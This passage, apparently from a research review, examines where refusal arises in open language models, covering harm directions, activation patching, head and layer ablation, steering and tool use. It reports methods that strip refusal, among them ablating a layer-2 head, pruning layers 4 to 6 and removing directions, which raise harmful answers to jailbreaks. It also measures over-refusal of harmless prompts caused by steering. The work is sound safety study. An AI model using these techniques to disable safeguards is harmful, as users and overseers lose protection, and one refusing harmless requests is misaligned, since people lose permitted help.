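The matrix $S_\ell$ describes how much prompts vary within each group, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to dimensions where this variation is large. The sequence $p_1, p_2, \dots$ is the prompt's harm trajectory.

For harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the trajectory stays near zero up to about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and exceeds about 0.4 near the end. For harmless prompts, it stays roughly flat or oscillates. The same pattern appears in Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The rise could come from many layers each adding a little. Because each layer has its own direction, it could also come from the directions being better in later layers.

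The layer at which harm first appears varies with the type of prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt define the onset as the first layer at which the trajectory passes the 90th percentile of the training trajectories. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average onset was layer 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. They explain the early onset for jailbreaks by saying that these prompts hide their intent and reveal it gradually, but that would suggest a late onset. Jailbreaks often have a distinctive style, and the early layers may be detecting that style.

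Their classifier gives another reason for caution. It scored 86.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, when it used trajectories from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 80.4 with only the layers up to 10, and 84.9 with only the layers from 22 upwards. It still scored 77.2 when random directions replaced the harm directions, so the early layers contribute little beyond what almost any direction would.

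To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction at one layer while the model answered 200 jailbreak prompts of a kind it normally refuses. They chose the layer where the trajectory rises fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18, and compared it with layers 4 and 30. They used Llama-Guard-3 to judge the first 50 tokens of each answer.

| Layer of ablation | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, OLMo2-7B |
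|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of fastest growth (about 14–18) | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The drop of about 34 points in the middle is too large to be chance. The paper gives the drops at the other two layers as 5 to 8 points, though its own table implies 2.5 to 6.5. Either way, the middle of the network matters more than its ends for this intervention. The experiment doesn't show that the effect is strongest where growth is fastest, because there are no results for layers such as 10 or 22. It also has no random-direction control, so some of the drop could come from disturbing the middle layers in any direction. The notation doesn't make clear whether the tests at layers 4 and 30 used those layers' own directions or the middle layer's direction, which might mean little at other layers.

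The model still refused about 60% of the prompts. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the whole difference between the group averages at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, the model refused only 1%, though they used plain harmful requests and not jailbreaks. A partial explanation is that removing an LDA direction erases the difference between the averages only if the two vectors are parallel, which they generally aren't, so the best direction for detecting a signal can be a poor one for removing it.

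It is also unclear whether this experiment removed a harm direction or a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues find that activations at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt reflect refusal. Mohammad and Bayazıt contrast harmful with harmless prompts at the last token and call the result a harm direction, but Arditi and colleagues make nearly the same contrast and call the result a refusal direction.

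### Where the refusal gets written

Other experiments look for a later step that turns recognition into refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* measures how much each attention or MLP component adds to the evidence for refusal in the residual stream. Attention makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in early layers. A probe can already tell these prompts apart in base models, but the MLPs of chat models add more evidence for refusal and do so more selectively for harmful prompts. After training, these MLP contributions are also more concentrated in late layers.

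Reblitz-Richardson's results fit the idea that models learn to recognise harm before they learn to refuse, but not the proposed roles of attention and MLPs. In OLMo-3-7B, the base model's closest equivalent of a refusal direction has a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's, so safety training seems to have created most of the chat model's direction. MLPs contribute just 38% of what the network writes at the last formatting tokens. No single attention head dominates the rest, and it takes 67 heads to account for 80% of the harm-related and moral part of attention's contribution. The two studies define writing differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

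*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, reports the clearest split between layers. Refusals and compliant answers differed most along the harm direction at layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to that direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The length of this change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, but activations usually grow with depth, so some of that increase is unrelated to refusal.

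The same study added the harm direction at layer 10. This made refusal words more likely when the researchers read predictions directly from nearby layers, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Zhao and colleagues, however, did get refusals by steering with a harmfulness direction. The two studies used different models and may have steered at different strengths, but the fading effect is still hard to explain if recognising harm automatically triggers refusal.

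*SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one). For one prompt that the probe confidently classified as harmful, skipping layer 21 turned a refusal into compliance. For another, running a previously skipped layer 20 restored the refusal. In these cases, recognising harm by layer 16 was evidently not enough to produce a refusal. Skipping some other late layer might disturb the answer just as much, so these cases don't show that layers 20 and 21 are special.

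### The first tokens of the answer

Activations can also be measured at each token of the model's answer. *HARC* averages them over the first 32 answer tokens and computes two more directions from these averages. The harmfulness direction contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones. The refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, so that differences between prompts don't affect the comparison.

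In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the answer-side harm and refusal directions falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, while in Qwen-2.5-7B it rises from 0.42 to 0.69. A layer that separates harm from refusal in one model may therefore separate them less clearly in another.

*HARC* also finds that activations during a harmful answer indicate harm even when those at the end of the request did not. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal is also strong during the answer, but the model keeps answering. By then the harmful text is part of the model's input, so the activations may only reflect what it has already written. *Bleeding Pathways* reports that safe and harmful answers become harder to tell apart as generation continues, and an average over 32 tokens could hide this change.

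These results bear on shallow alignment. *HARC* cites Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), whose *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer. "Shallow" here refers to position in the answer, not to layers, so a change confined to the first three tokens could involve every layer. A method that scores only the first answer token measures only this early effect and may miss layers that help a model stop later in its answer.

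### What a two-step account predicts

If earlier layers recognise harm at the request tokens and later layers turn this into refusal at the end of the prompt, probes should detect harm in base models as well as chat models. Steering with the harmfulness direction should work in earlier layers, and steering with the refusal direction should work in later ones. Patching should change the answer when it replaces early activations at the request tokens or later activations at the last token. It should have little effect when it replaces later activations at the request tokens or early activations at the last token.

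Removing a layer that helps recognise harm should damage both recognition and refusal, whereas removing one that only helps produce the refusal should stop the model refusing but leave its recognition of harm intact. Comparing the weights of the base model and the safety-trained model should point mainly to the later layers, because the base model already recognises harm. Transplanting those layers into the base model might be enough to make it refuse. In line with this, Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal judgement of harm. Importance scores based on the refusal output should favour later weights than scores based on separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Editing either group of layers could work, but editing the later ones should also affect refusals unrelated to harm.

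That last prediction has some support. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that models use largely the same direction to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they can't answer. This suggests that models have a general refusal step and that harm is only one of its triggers. However, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* finds that ablating one direction across the network suppressed refusals of harmful requests much more than mistaken refusals of harmless ones. If both kinds of refusal passed through a single final step, removing it should have suppressed them about equally.

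The order of the steps may also vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests and found that Llama-3.1-8B's refusal was largely fixed before layer 16, since removing harmful content at that layer no longer shifted it reliably. In OLMo-3-7B, the same change still had an effect at the corresponding layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers where *HARC* finds harm and refusal most separate may therefore mostly carry out a decision made earlier.

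## Activation patching: which layers change the answer

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes, as Reblitz-Richardson did with matched requests. Steering can only test a direction that someone has already computed, but patching a whole activation doesn't require one because the replacement is an activation the model produced itself.

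### One experiment, step by step

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers run the model on both prompts of a pair and save the residual stream at each layer. They then run the harmful prompt again, but at one layer $l$ they replace the stream with the one saved from the harmless prompt. The later layers run as usual on the replacement.

The paper measures the result with logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them to probabilities. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the logit of the most probable refusal token minus the logit of the most probable compliance token. The normalised effect of patching layer $l$ is

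$$\Delta^{(l)} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it moved the difference all the way to its value on the harmless prompt.

Suppose that $\mathcal{L}$ is 6 on the harmful prompt, −4 on the harmless one and 1 after patching. The effect is (1 − 6)/(−4 − 6) = 0.5. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the refusal token was about 400 times as likely as the compliance token before the patch ($e^6$) and 2.7 times as likely after it ($e^1$). The patch moved $\mathcal{L}$ halfway to its value on the harmless prompt, but the model would still refuse. In this example the preferred token changes only when the effect exceeds 0.6, so an effect of 0.5 at some layer does not mean that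 patching that layer stops half of all refusals.

Effects can also be negative. If patching raised $\mathcal{L}$ from 6 to 8, the effect would be −0.2, meaning the original activation had been suppressing refusal.

The normalisation is unreliable when the two prompts get similar answers. If $\mathcal{L}$ were 5 on the harmless prompt, a shift of half a logit would count as an effect of 0.5. When the researchers ran one of their Gemma models twice under the same settings, its answers to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. They warn that this instability can affect the normalised estimates.

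Putting harmless activations into a harmful run is closer to a test of necessity than of sufficiency, unlike copying in the other direction.

### A whole stream, a head or an MLP

Patching the residual stream at one layer replaces the combined output of all the layers up to that point, so a large effect at layer 28 may come entirely from earlier layers.

Patching the last position at a late layer succeeds almost by construction. The model computes the first token of its answer from the residual stream at that position after the final layer, so replacing that vector with the one from the harmless run produces exactly the harmless run's logits. The effect is then 1, whatever the mechanism of refusal. Before the first layer, the same position holds the embedding of a formatting token that is identical in both prompts, so replacing it has an effect of 0. The effect must therefore rise from 0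 to 1 somewhere in between, and only the layers where it rises are informative.

We learn even less from patching every position at once. If the prompts have the same length, replacing all the embeddings gives the model the harmless prompt, and the effect is 1 at every layer. The formula in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* has no index for token position, which makes its layer curves harder to interpret.

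Each layer's attention has several heads, which read from earlier tokens independently and add their results to the stream. Patching one head or one MLP replaces only what that component adds to the harmful run's stream, so the effect measures how much that contribution matters when everything before it still comes from the harmful prompt. These effects need not add up to 1, because two components may do the same job, or a later one may compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

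Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so patching each of them separately on hundreds of prompts is expensive. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead:

$$\alpha = (h_{\text{harmless}} - h_{\text{harmful}}) \cdot \nabla_{h_{\text{harmful}}} \mathcal{L}$$

This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It assumes that $\mathcal{L}$ changes linearly between the two activations, and if the change is far from linear, even the sign of the estimate can be wrong. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses it only to choose which heads to test with actual activation patching.

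### Three training objectives in three models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained its own models from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42) and Qwen3-8B (36). It used three training objectives: supervised fine-tuning (SFT); reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT), which adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe before each example answer; and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).

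Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Any difference between ORPO and the other two could therefore come from the data as well as the objective.

Patching the stream had its largest effect in late layers in every model and under every objective, but the method would give this result almost regardless of how refusal works. In Llama trained with SFT or ORPO, the effect was already positive at the first layer, fell to its lowest value at layer 12 and then rose gradually. The paper suggests that early layers recognise harmful content and that layers from 16 onwards carry out the refusal. However, a patch that covers the words of the request partly replaces the request itself, which alone could produce an effect at the first layer.

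Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction at layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, and the small replication found the strongest ablation effect at the same layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The patching results for this layer thus seem to contradict the steering results. Differences between the models may explain some of this. The steering studies used Meta's own chat models, whereas the home-trained SFT version of Llama refuses much less reliably and gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset 47.8% of the time. Another possible explanation is that around layer 12 information about harm is present both at the request tokens and at the end of the prompt, so replacing one copy leaves the other. Patching each position separately would help settle this.

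The paper then patched individual heads and MLPs, but only in the five layers where patching the stream had the largest effect. Late layers tend to show the largest effects automatically, so the search was unlikely to find an important head in layer 5 or layer 12. The table gives the highest-ranked component in each model. The layer numbers appear to count from 0. Rank stability is the average correlation between the original ranking of components and the rankings from resampled prompt pairs, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

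| Model | Objective | Highest-ranked component | Relative depth | Rank stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | Head 25, layer 30 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 31 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | MLP, layer 29 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | MLP, layer 40 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 39 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | MLP, layer 38 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
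| Qwen3-8B | SFT | MLP, layer 32 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ra-SFT | MLP, layer 31 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | MLP, layer 32 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Changing the training objective moves the top component by at most two layers. Its location also varies little between architectures, with an average relative depth of 0.94 in Llama, 0.93 in Gemma and 0.88 in Qwen. There is no sign that the objective shifts the location more than the architecture does, but the search covered only five layers per model, so it could hardly have found a large shift.

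The training objective more clearly affects which kind of component matters and whether it works for or against refusal. In Llama trained with SFT, replacing the output of head 25 in layer 30 had an effect of −0.33, so this head worked against refusal. The same head had weaker effects under Ra-SFT (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). Under Ra-SFT, the MLP in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90, nearly the whole gap between the harmful and harmless runs.

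In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects under SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. Small changes in the prompts therefore reorder them, which explains the low rank stability. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under every objective. Under ORPO, the strongest attention head reached +0.19, compared with +0.48 for the MLP in layer 32.

The paper concludes that training on reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit in all three architectures. MLPs do dominate in all three Ra-SFT models, but the leading MLP promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36). The Gemma and Qwen models also write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had to remove it to identify refusals. If that reasoning influences whether the model refuses, patching the prompt identifies only part of what causes the refusal.

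*Beyond Shallow Alignment* also compared steering at the layers with the largest patching effects with steering at the layers where the refusal direction is longest relative to the activations. In Gemma with Ra-SFT, steering towards refusal at layers 22–26, where the direction is long, reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at layers 27, 28, 37, 39 and 40, which had the largest patching effects, reduced them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The difference was larger in Qwen with SFT, where harmful answers fell from 32.8% to 5.6% with steering at the long-direction layers and from 31.2% to 20.4% with steering at the patching layers. However, steering at the long-direction layers also reduced Qwen's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 59.0% to 30.0%.

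So the layers that patching ranked highest were worse places to steer, but the comparison wasn't quite even. According to the paper's formulas, the researchers divide each layer's direction by the average length of the activations in that layer and multiply it by the same strength in every layer, so the added vector is longest in the layers they chose for having a long direction. A change in an earlier layer also has more layers left to act through.

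### A single attention head in layer 2

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat in turn and found that head 26 in layer 2, at a relative depth of about 0.06, mattered most for refusal. A search that tested only late layers would have missed this result, which is the best known on attention heads.

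An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads either by making all the weights equal, so that the head no longer gives some tokens more weight than others, or by leaving the weights alone and scaling the head's output down almost to zero. To score a head on one prompt, they computed the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the head disabled. To score it on a whole dataset, they measured how far disabling it rotated the main axes along which the top layer's activations vary.

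Setting the weights equal in the highest-scoring head raised the average share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-chat answered from 0.04 to 0.64. That head was chosen separately for each prompt, but a single head chosen for a whole dataset did almost as well, raising the share by 0.63 and 0.58 on two datasets. Ablating most heads made hardly any difference. Ablating three heads together raised the share by 0.72 and 0.68, and ablating five raised it slightly less, because heavier ablation tends to produce nonsense, which doesn't count as a harmful answer.

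Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction for the same model from layer 14. A head in layer 2 might gather information about the request that those later layers depend on, which would fit the idea that models recognise harm before they produce a refusal. But a head with equalised attention weights still adds an average over all the earlier tokens. That average may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and the disturbance then passes through the rest of the network.

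The other ablation gives this worry some support. When Zhou and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the heads that this ablation ranked highest across a dataset, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 0.02 on one dataset and not at all on the other. They think this is because refusal depends on heads extracting the right information from the prompt. The two ablations selected largely different heads, so these figures don't show what silencing head 26 would do. Equalising the weights had little effect on five tests of reading and reasoning, which supports their interpretation because it means the change didn't simply break the model.

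Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's and left everything else unchanged. The modified model refused almost as reliably as before. A head can therefore matter for refusal even if safety training barely needed to change it.

### When the model can call tools

These patching and ablation experiments measure refusal in text. Many models can also call tools, so a harmful response can be an action, such as sending an email. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful tasks with and without tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of them in ordinary chat, 55.1% when it could see the tools but was told to reply in prose, and 9.6% when told to use the tools. Across the eight models, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points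 between ordinary chat and tool use.

The models still encoded whether a task was harmful, since a harm direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But that direction differed from the one computed from tool prompts. At the deepest layer measured, the cosine between the two ranged from 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.71 in GPT-OSS-20B, while directions computed from two halves of a set of prompts of the same kind had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. In most models the chat and tool directions became less similar with depth. Rodríguez and colleagues disregard the first 30% of the layers because the estimates there are too noisy, so it isn't clear whether the directions start out the same.

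The models refused less often when they had tools, even at the same position along the harm direction, which suggests that tools change how recognition of harm turns into refusal. To test whether different components carry the harm signal in chat and in tool use, Rodríguez and colleagues found the neurons in four late MLP layers that contributed most to it in each setting. In the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, ablating the chat neurons weakened the chat signal more than ablating the tool neurons did, and the reverse held for the tool signal. Attention heads showed no consistent split between the two settings. The experiment covers only those four layers, so it can't show whether different layers become important when tools are present.

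Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, came closer to a direct test by patching tool runs with values from chat. They wrote matched chat and tool versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. They computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts. Then, at one layer per model, they set the component of the tool run's activation along that direction to its value in the matching chat run. This changes much less than replacing the whole activation, and it tests only that direction.

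| Model | Layer / total | Cosine of chat and tool directions | Chat refusals before and after ablation | Unsafe calls prevented by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 33 / 40 | 0.74 | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 26 / 32 | 0.77 | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 26 / 32 | 0.39 | 68% → 33% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51 / 62 | 0.80 | 66% → 100% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67 / 80 | 0.21 | 71% → 59% | 13% |

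Restoring the chat value prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but of only about 39 calls, because Gemma made unsafe calls on just 13% of the 300 test prompts. In all five models, most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped calling any tool. When a patched model did call a tool, the call was still unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The direction seems to have more effect on whether the model calls a tool than on whether the call is safe. It works better as a warning sign, since a low value predicted unsafe calls with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

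The direction didn't work well in chat either. Ablating it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often, the opposite of what a refusal direction should do. (For Gemma, the table gives the result for an adjusted direction, because ablating the original one produced degenerate text.)

The choice of layer may partly explain this result. Gupta and colleagues searched between 35% and 85% of the network's depth and chose the layer where the harmful and harmless averages were furthest apart. Activations generally get longer with depth, so this rule favours later layers, and all five chosen layers are at 81% to 84%. Arditi and colleagues' 80% cut-off would have excluded all five, and only Command-R's direction passed their KL test for side effects. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a well-chosen direction from the middle of the network would perform with tools.

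Both tool studies include Llama-3.1-70B and report low cosines between its chat and tool directions, 0.21 and 0.26. This is fairly good evidence that a direction found on plain text doesn't carry over intact to tool use in this model. The cosines for Gemma differ much more, at 0.80 for Gemma 3 and 0.22 to 0.25 for the Gemma 4 models, though the prompts also differed. Neither study patched layers one at a time with tools available, so we don't know whether the same layers still matter.

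### What else a patch changes

A logit difference does not measure how the same intervention would affect other requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects, but it uses "activation patching" to mean steering a model towards refusal to repair a known failure, without swapping activations between prompts.

They collected 400 harmful prompts that eight models had answered, 50 for each model. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours keep the structure of the original request and five reuse its alarming words. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the neighbours. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

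| Steering method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |

AST steers every prompt the same way, while the other three methods are designed to steer mainly when a prompt looks harmful. All four made the model refuse many more harmless neighbours. With AlphaSteer, the extra refusals were mostly of neighbours that shared the harmful request's structure, so it seems to have responded more to the form of the question than to its vocabulary.

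Canesse and colleagues compare methods, not layers, so their results can't show whether intervening early or late does less damage. They do cast doubt on MMLU as a common check for damage. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* used it to track side effects when steering Gemma towards refusal, and took the stable scores as evidence that safety and general ability are represented separately. But CAST also left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged, and the model still refused 29% of the harmless neighbours.

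## Removing and rescaling whole layers

Activation patching keeps every layer in place and replaces the activations passed between them. A coarser test is to remove a whole layer, or multiply its weights by a constant, and see whether the model still refuses. Two studies did this with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Both called the layers they found "safety layers", but one identified layers 4 to 6 and the other layers 6 to 14.

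### Taking out runs of layers

A transformer still runs when a layer is missing, because every layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it. The next layer simply receives the stream as the previous one left it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, used this to look for the layers behind refusal. (Wei Zhao, the first author, is not the Zhao of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.) They write the removal of layers $l$ to $l+n$ from a model $f$ with $L$ layers as

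$$f_{l,n} = P(f, l, n), \qquad 1 \le l \le L, \quad 0 \le n \le \min(L/2,\ L-l)$$

They number the layers from 0 but never remove layer 0, because it is important to the model's initial processing of the input. They also remove at most about half of the layers, since a model missing more than that rarely produces meaningful text. Within these limits, there are still almost 400 different runs of consecutive layers to remove from a 32-layer model.

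For each harmful prompt, they lengthen the run of removed layers until the pruned model gives a harmful answer or its answers turn into nonsense. Suppose the model still refuses when they remove layer 4 alone or layers 4 and 5, but answers when they remove layers 4 to 6. Then layers 4, 5 and 6 each gain one count. After all the prompts, the $k$ layers with the highest totals are the safety layers.

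Zhao and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B with 100 harmful prompts. Removing the safety layers made all four models give harmful answers more often, though the share of harmful answers did not go much above 60% in any of them. The safety layers were mostly early ones, and almost none of the later layers seemed to take part. To choose layers for their defence, which retrains some of the model's layers, they used another 200 prompts and took the top three layers in Llama-2-7B (4, 5 and 6) and the top five in Mistral-7B (2 to 6), so the width of each band was the researchers' choice.

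GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, and an answer that was neither a refusal nor harmful counted as a failed attempt. This avoids a basic error in removal experiments, counting gibberish as a loss of refusal. A pruned model that gives a relevant harmful answer must still process much of the request correctly.

The Mistral result has a separate problem. With all its layers intact, Mistral-7B answered 64.8% of plain harmful requests, so it had little refusal to lose. To make weakly aligned models such as Mistral and Vicuna refuse, Zhao and colleagues added a message telling them to be safe and avoid harmful content. In a test of such a message as a defence, the share of requests Mistral answered fell to 3.3%. Their description suggests that the pruning analysis also used a message like this. If so, removing layers 2 to 6 may have weakened the model's ability to follow the message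 rather than its trained refusal. Llama-2-7B is the better test case because it refused all the plain requests without any message.

### Which layer gets the credit

The counting rule gives every layer in a successful run the same credit, including layers whose removal made no difference. Suppose that only layer 6 matters, that removing it always ends refusal, and that the search starts once from each layer. The run that starts at layer 6 contains only that layer, the run that starts at layer 5 contains layers 5 and 6, and the run that starts at layer 1 contains layers 1 to 6. Layer 6 therefore gets six counts, layer 5 gets five, and so on down to one for layer 1. Layers after 6 get none.

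In this example the top three layers are 4, 5 and 6 and the top five are 2 to 6, the same sets that Zhao and colleagues selected in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Their actual counts are spread more widely than in the example, so a single decisive layer is probably not the whole explanation. But we can't tell from the selected layers alone whether three layers matter or whether one does and its neighbours were just removed along with it. We could settle this by putting each layer of a successful run back in turn to see which one restores refusal.

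Redundancy could produce the opposite error. If two distant late layers can each turn recognition of harm into a refusal, removing one still leaves the other to produce the refusal. Neither is counted unless the removed run is long enough to include both, and removing that many layers may make the model produce nonsense. The *SafeDepth* case in which skipping layer 21 turned a refusal into compliance is a reason not to treat a low count as proof that a late layer does nothing, though it doesn't overturn the pruning result.

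### Layers that favour the harmful answer

The pruning study also looks for "toxic layers", which favour a harmful answer when a jailbreak succeeds. At each layer $l$, Zhao and colleagues pass the residual stream $h_l$ through the model's own output step, as though $l$ were the last layer. This gives a score $\mathbf{v}_l$ for every token in the vocabulary. They then compare the score of the token that the full model really produced, $t_{\text{toxic}}$, with the highest score at that layer:

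$$T(h_l) = \frac{\mathbf{v}_l(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max(\mathbf{v}_l)}$$

If the full model answers "Sure" and an intermediate layer gives 0.6 to "Sorry" and 0.4 to "Sure", that layer's toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Zhao and colleagues treat a layer as toxic when its average score exceeds 0.5. They selected layers 29, 30 and 31 in both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

The last layer was almost certain to be selected. If the model outputs its most probable token, that token has the highest score at the last layer by definition, so $T$ is exactly 1 there. The layers just before it usually favour similar tokens. For a prompt that the model refuses, the same calculation with "Sorry" in place of "Sure" would probably select the same layers. The score identifies where the model's wording becomes fixed, whichever answer it gives, so it is weak evidence that these layers are specifically related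 to harm.

### Angles between pairs of prompts

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, doesn't remove anything. Its method has two steps, and the first only observes the model. (Shen Li, its first author, is not the Li of the 2026 replication.)

The researchers ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions through each of four chat models and recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt in every layer. They then drew random pairs of harmless questions, and random pairs with one harmless and one harmful question, and computed the cosine similarity within each pair. Turning the cosines into angles and averaging gives one number per layer:

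$$\Delta_\ell = \overline{\theta}_\ell(\text{harmless}, \text{harmful}) - \overline{\theta}_\ell(\text{harmless}, \text{harmless})$$

The second term is needed because any two questions differ somewhat. If harmless pairs have a typical cosine of 0.9 at some layer and mixed pairs have 0.8, the angles are about 26° and 37°, and $\Delta_\ell$ is 11°. If harmfulness did not affect the angle, $\Delta_\ell$ would be close to 0.

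The curves have three phases in all four models. Over the first few layers, the two kinds of pair have nearly the same angles. The gap between them then widens quickly and finally levels off. In the paper's interpretation, the model first takes in the sentence, then detects malicious intent, and then works out the meaning in more detail. The phase where the gap widens gives a first estimate of the safety layers.

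In a similar analysis for the pruning study, Zhao and colleagues edited 50 jailbreak prompts step by step into plain harmful and harmless versions. Activations for all three versions were very similar in layers 0 to 10. The harmless version separated from the other two from layer 11, while the harmful and jailbreak versions stayed similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late layers. The three versions shared most of their words, which would keep early activations similar, but the result still fits poorly with the study's claim that layers 2 to 6 recognise harm, because its own similarity measure shows little difference between harmful and harmless prompts in those layers.

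### Why the first layers look alike

The two findings can both be right. The angle analysis uses the last token, which is part of the template and identical in every prompt, so the angles for both kinds of pair must start near zero and can grow only as attention brings in information from the request. A flat first phase means that little information about harm has reached the last token yet, but the first layers may already be processing the harmful words at their own positions in the request.

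If so, removing layers 4 to 6 would disrupt the processing at the request tokens, leaving no useful information for the last token to draw on a few layers later. The angle analysis would detect only that later step. Repeating the analysis at the last token of the request, where the harmfulness direction gave the clearest results, would show whether the gap appears at an earlier layer there.

### No gap in base models

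*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* repeats the analysis on the base versions of the Llama and Gemma models. (Phi-3 has no public base version.) The gap between the two kinds of pair doesn't appear in these base models, and the paper concludes that safety training creates the safety layers.

That seems to contradict the probes that separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models, and Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models' activations already line up with the refusal direction on harmful prompts. But a probe needs only one direction, whereas an angle depends on every dimension of the activation. Suppose that activations have length 100 and that those for two harmless prompts are typically 30° apart. If harm shifts an activation by 5 along a direction unrelated to all the other differences, the angle between a harmful and a harmless prompt is only about 0.12° larger.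 That increase would be too small to see on a plot, but a probe would separate the groups easily if prompts otherwise vary little along that direction.

The base-model result is good evidence that safety training makes the difference much larger at the last token. But base models may still represent harm, and training may not have changed the weights of the layers where the difference appears. Training could have strengthened the signal earlier in the network, and unchanged middle layers could then have amplified it.

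The gap could also arise simply because the harmful questions differ from the harmless ones in subject and style. Base models showed no gap on the same questions, which is evidence against this explanation. However, chat models may gather more information of every kind at the last token, including the topic. Comparing harmless questions about cooking with harmless questions about law would show how large a gap topic alone produces.

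### Multiplying weights to find the edges

The angle curves rise smoothly, so they don't show exactly where the safety layers begin or end. The second step of the method multiplies all the weights in a range of layers by a constant $\alpha$ and counts how many harmless questions the model then refuses. The test set has over 700 of these questions, which contain alarming verbs, like the question about killing a process.

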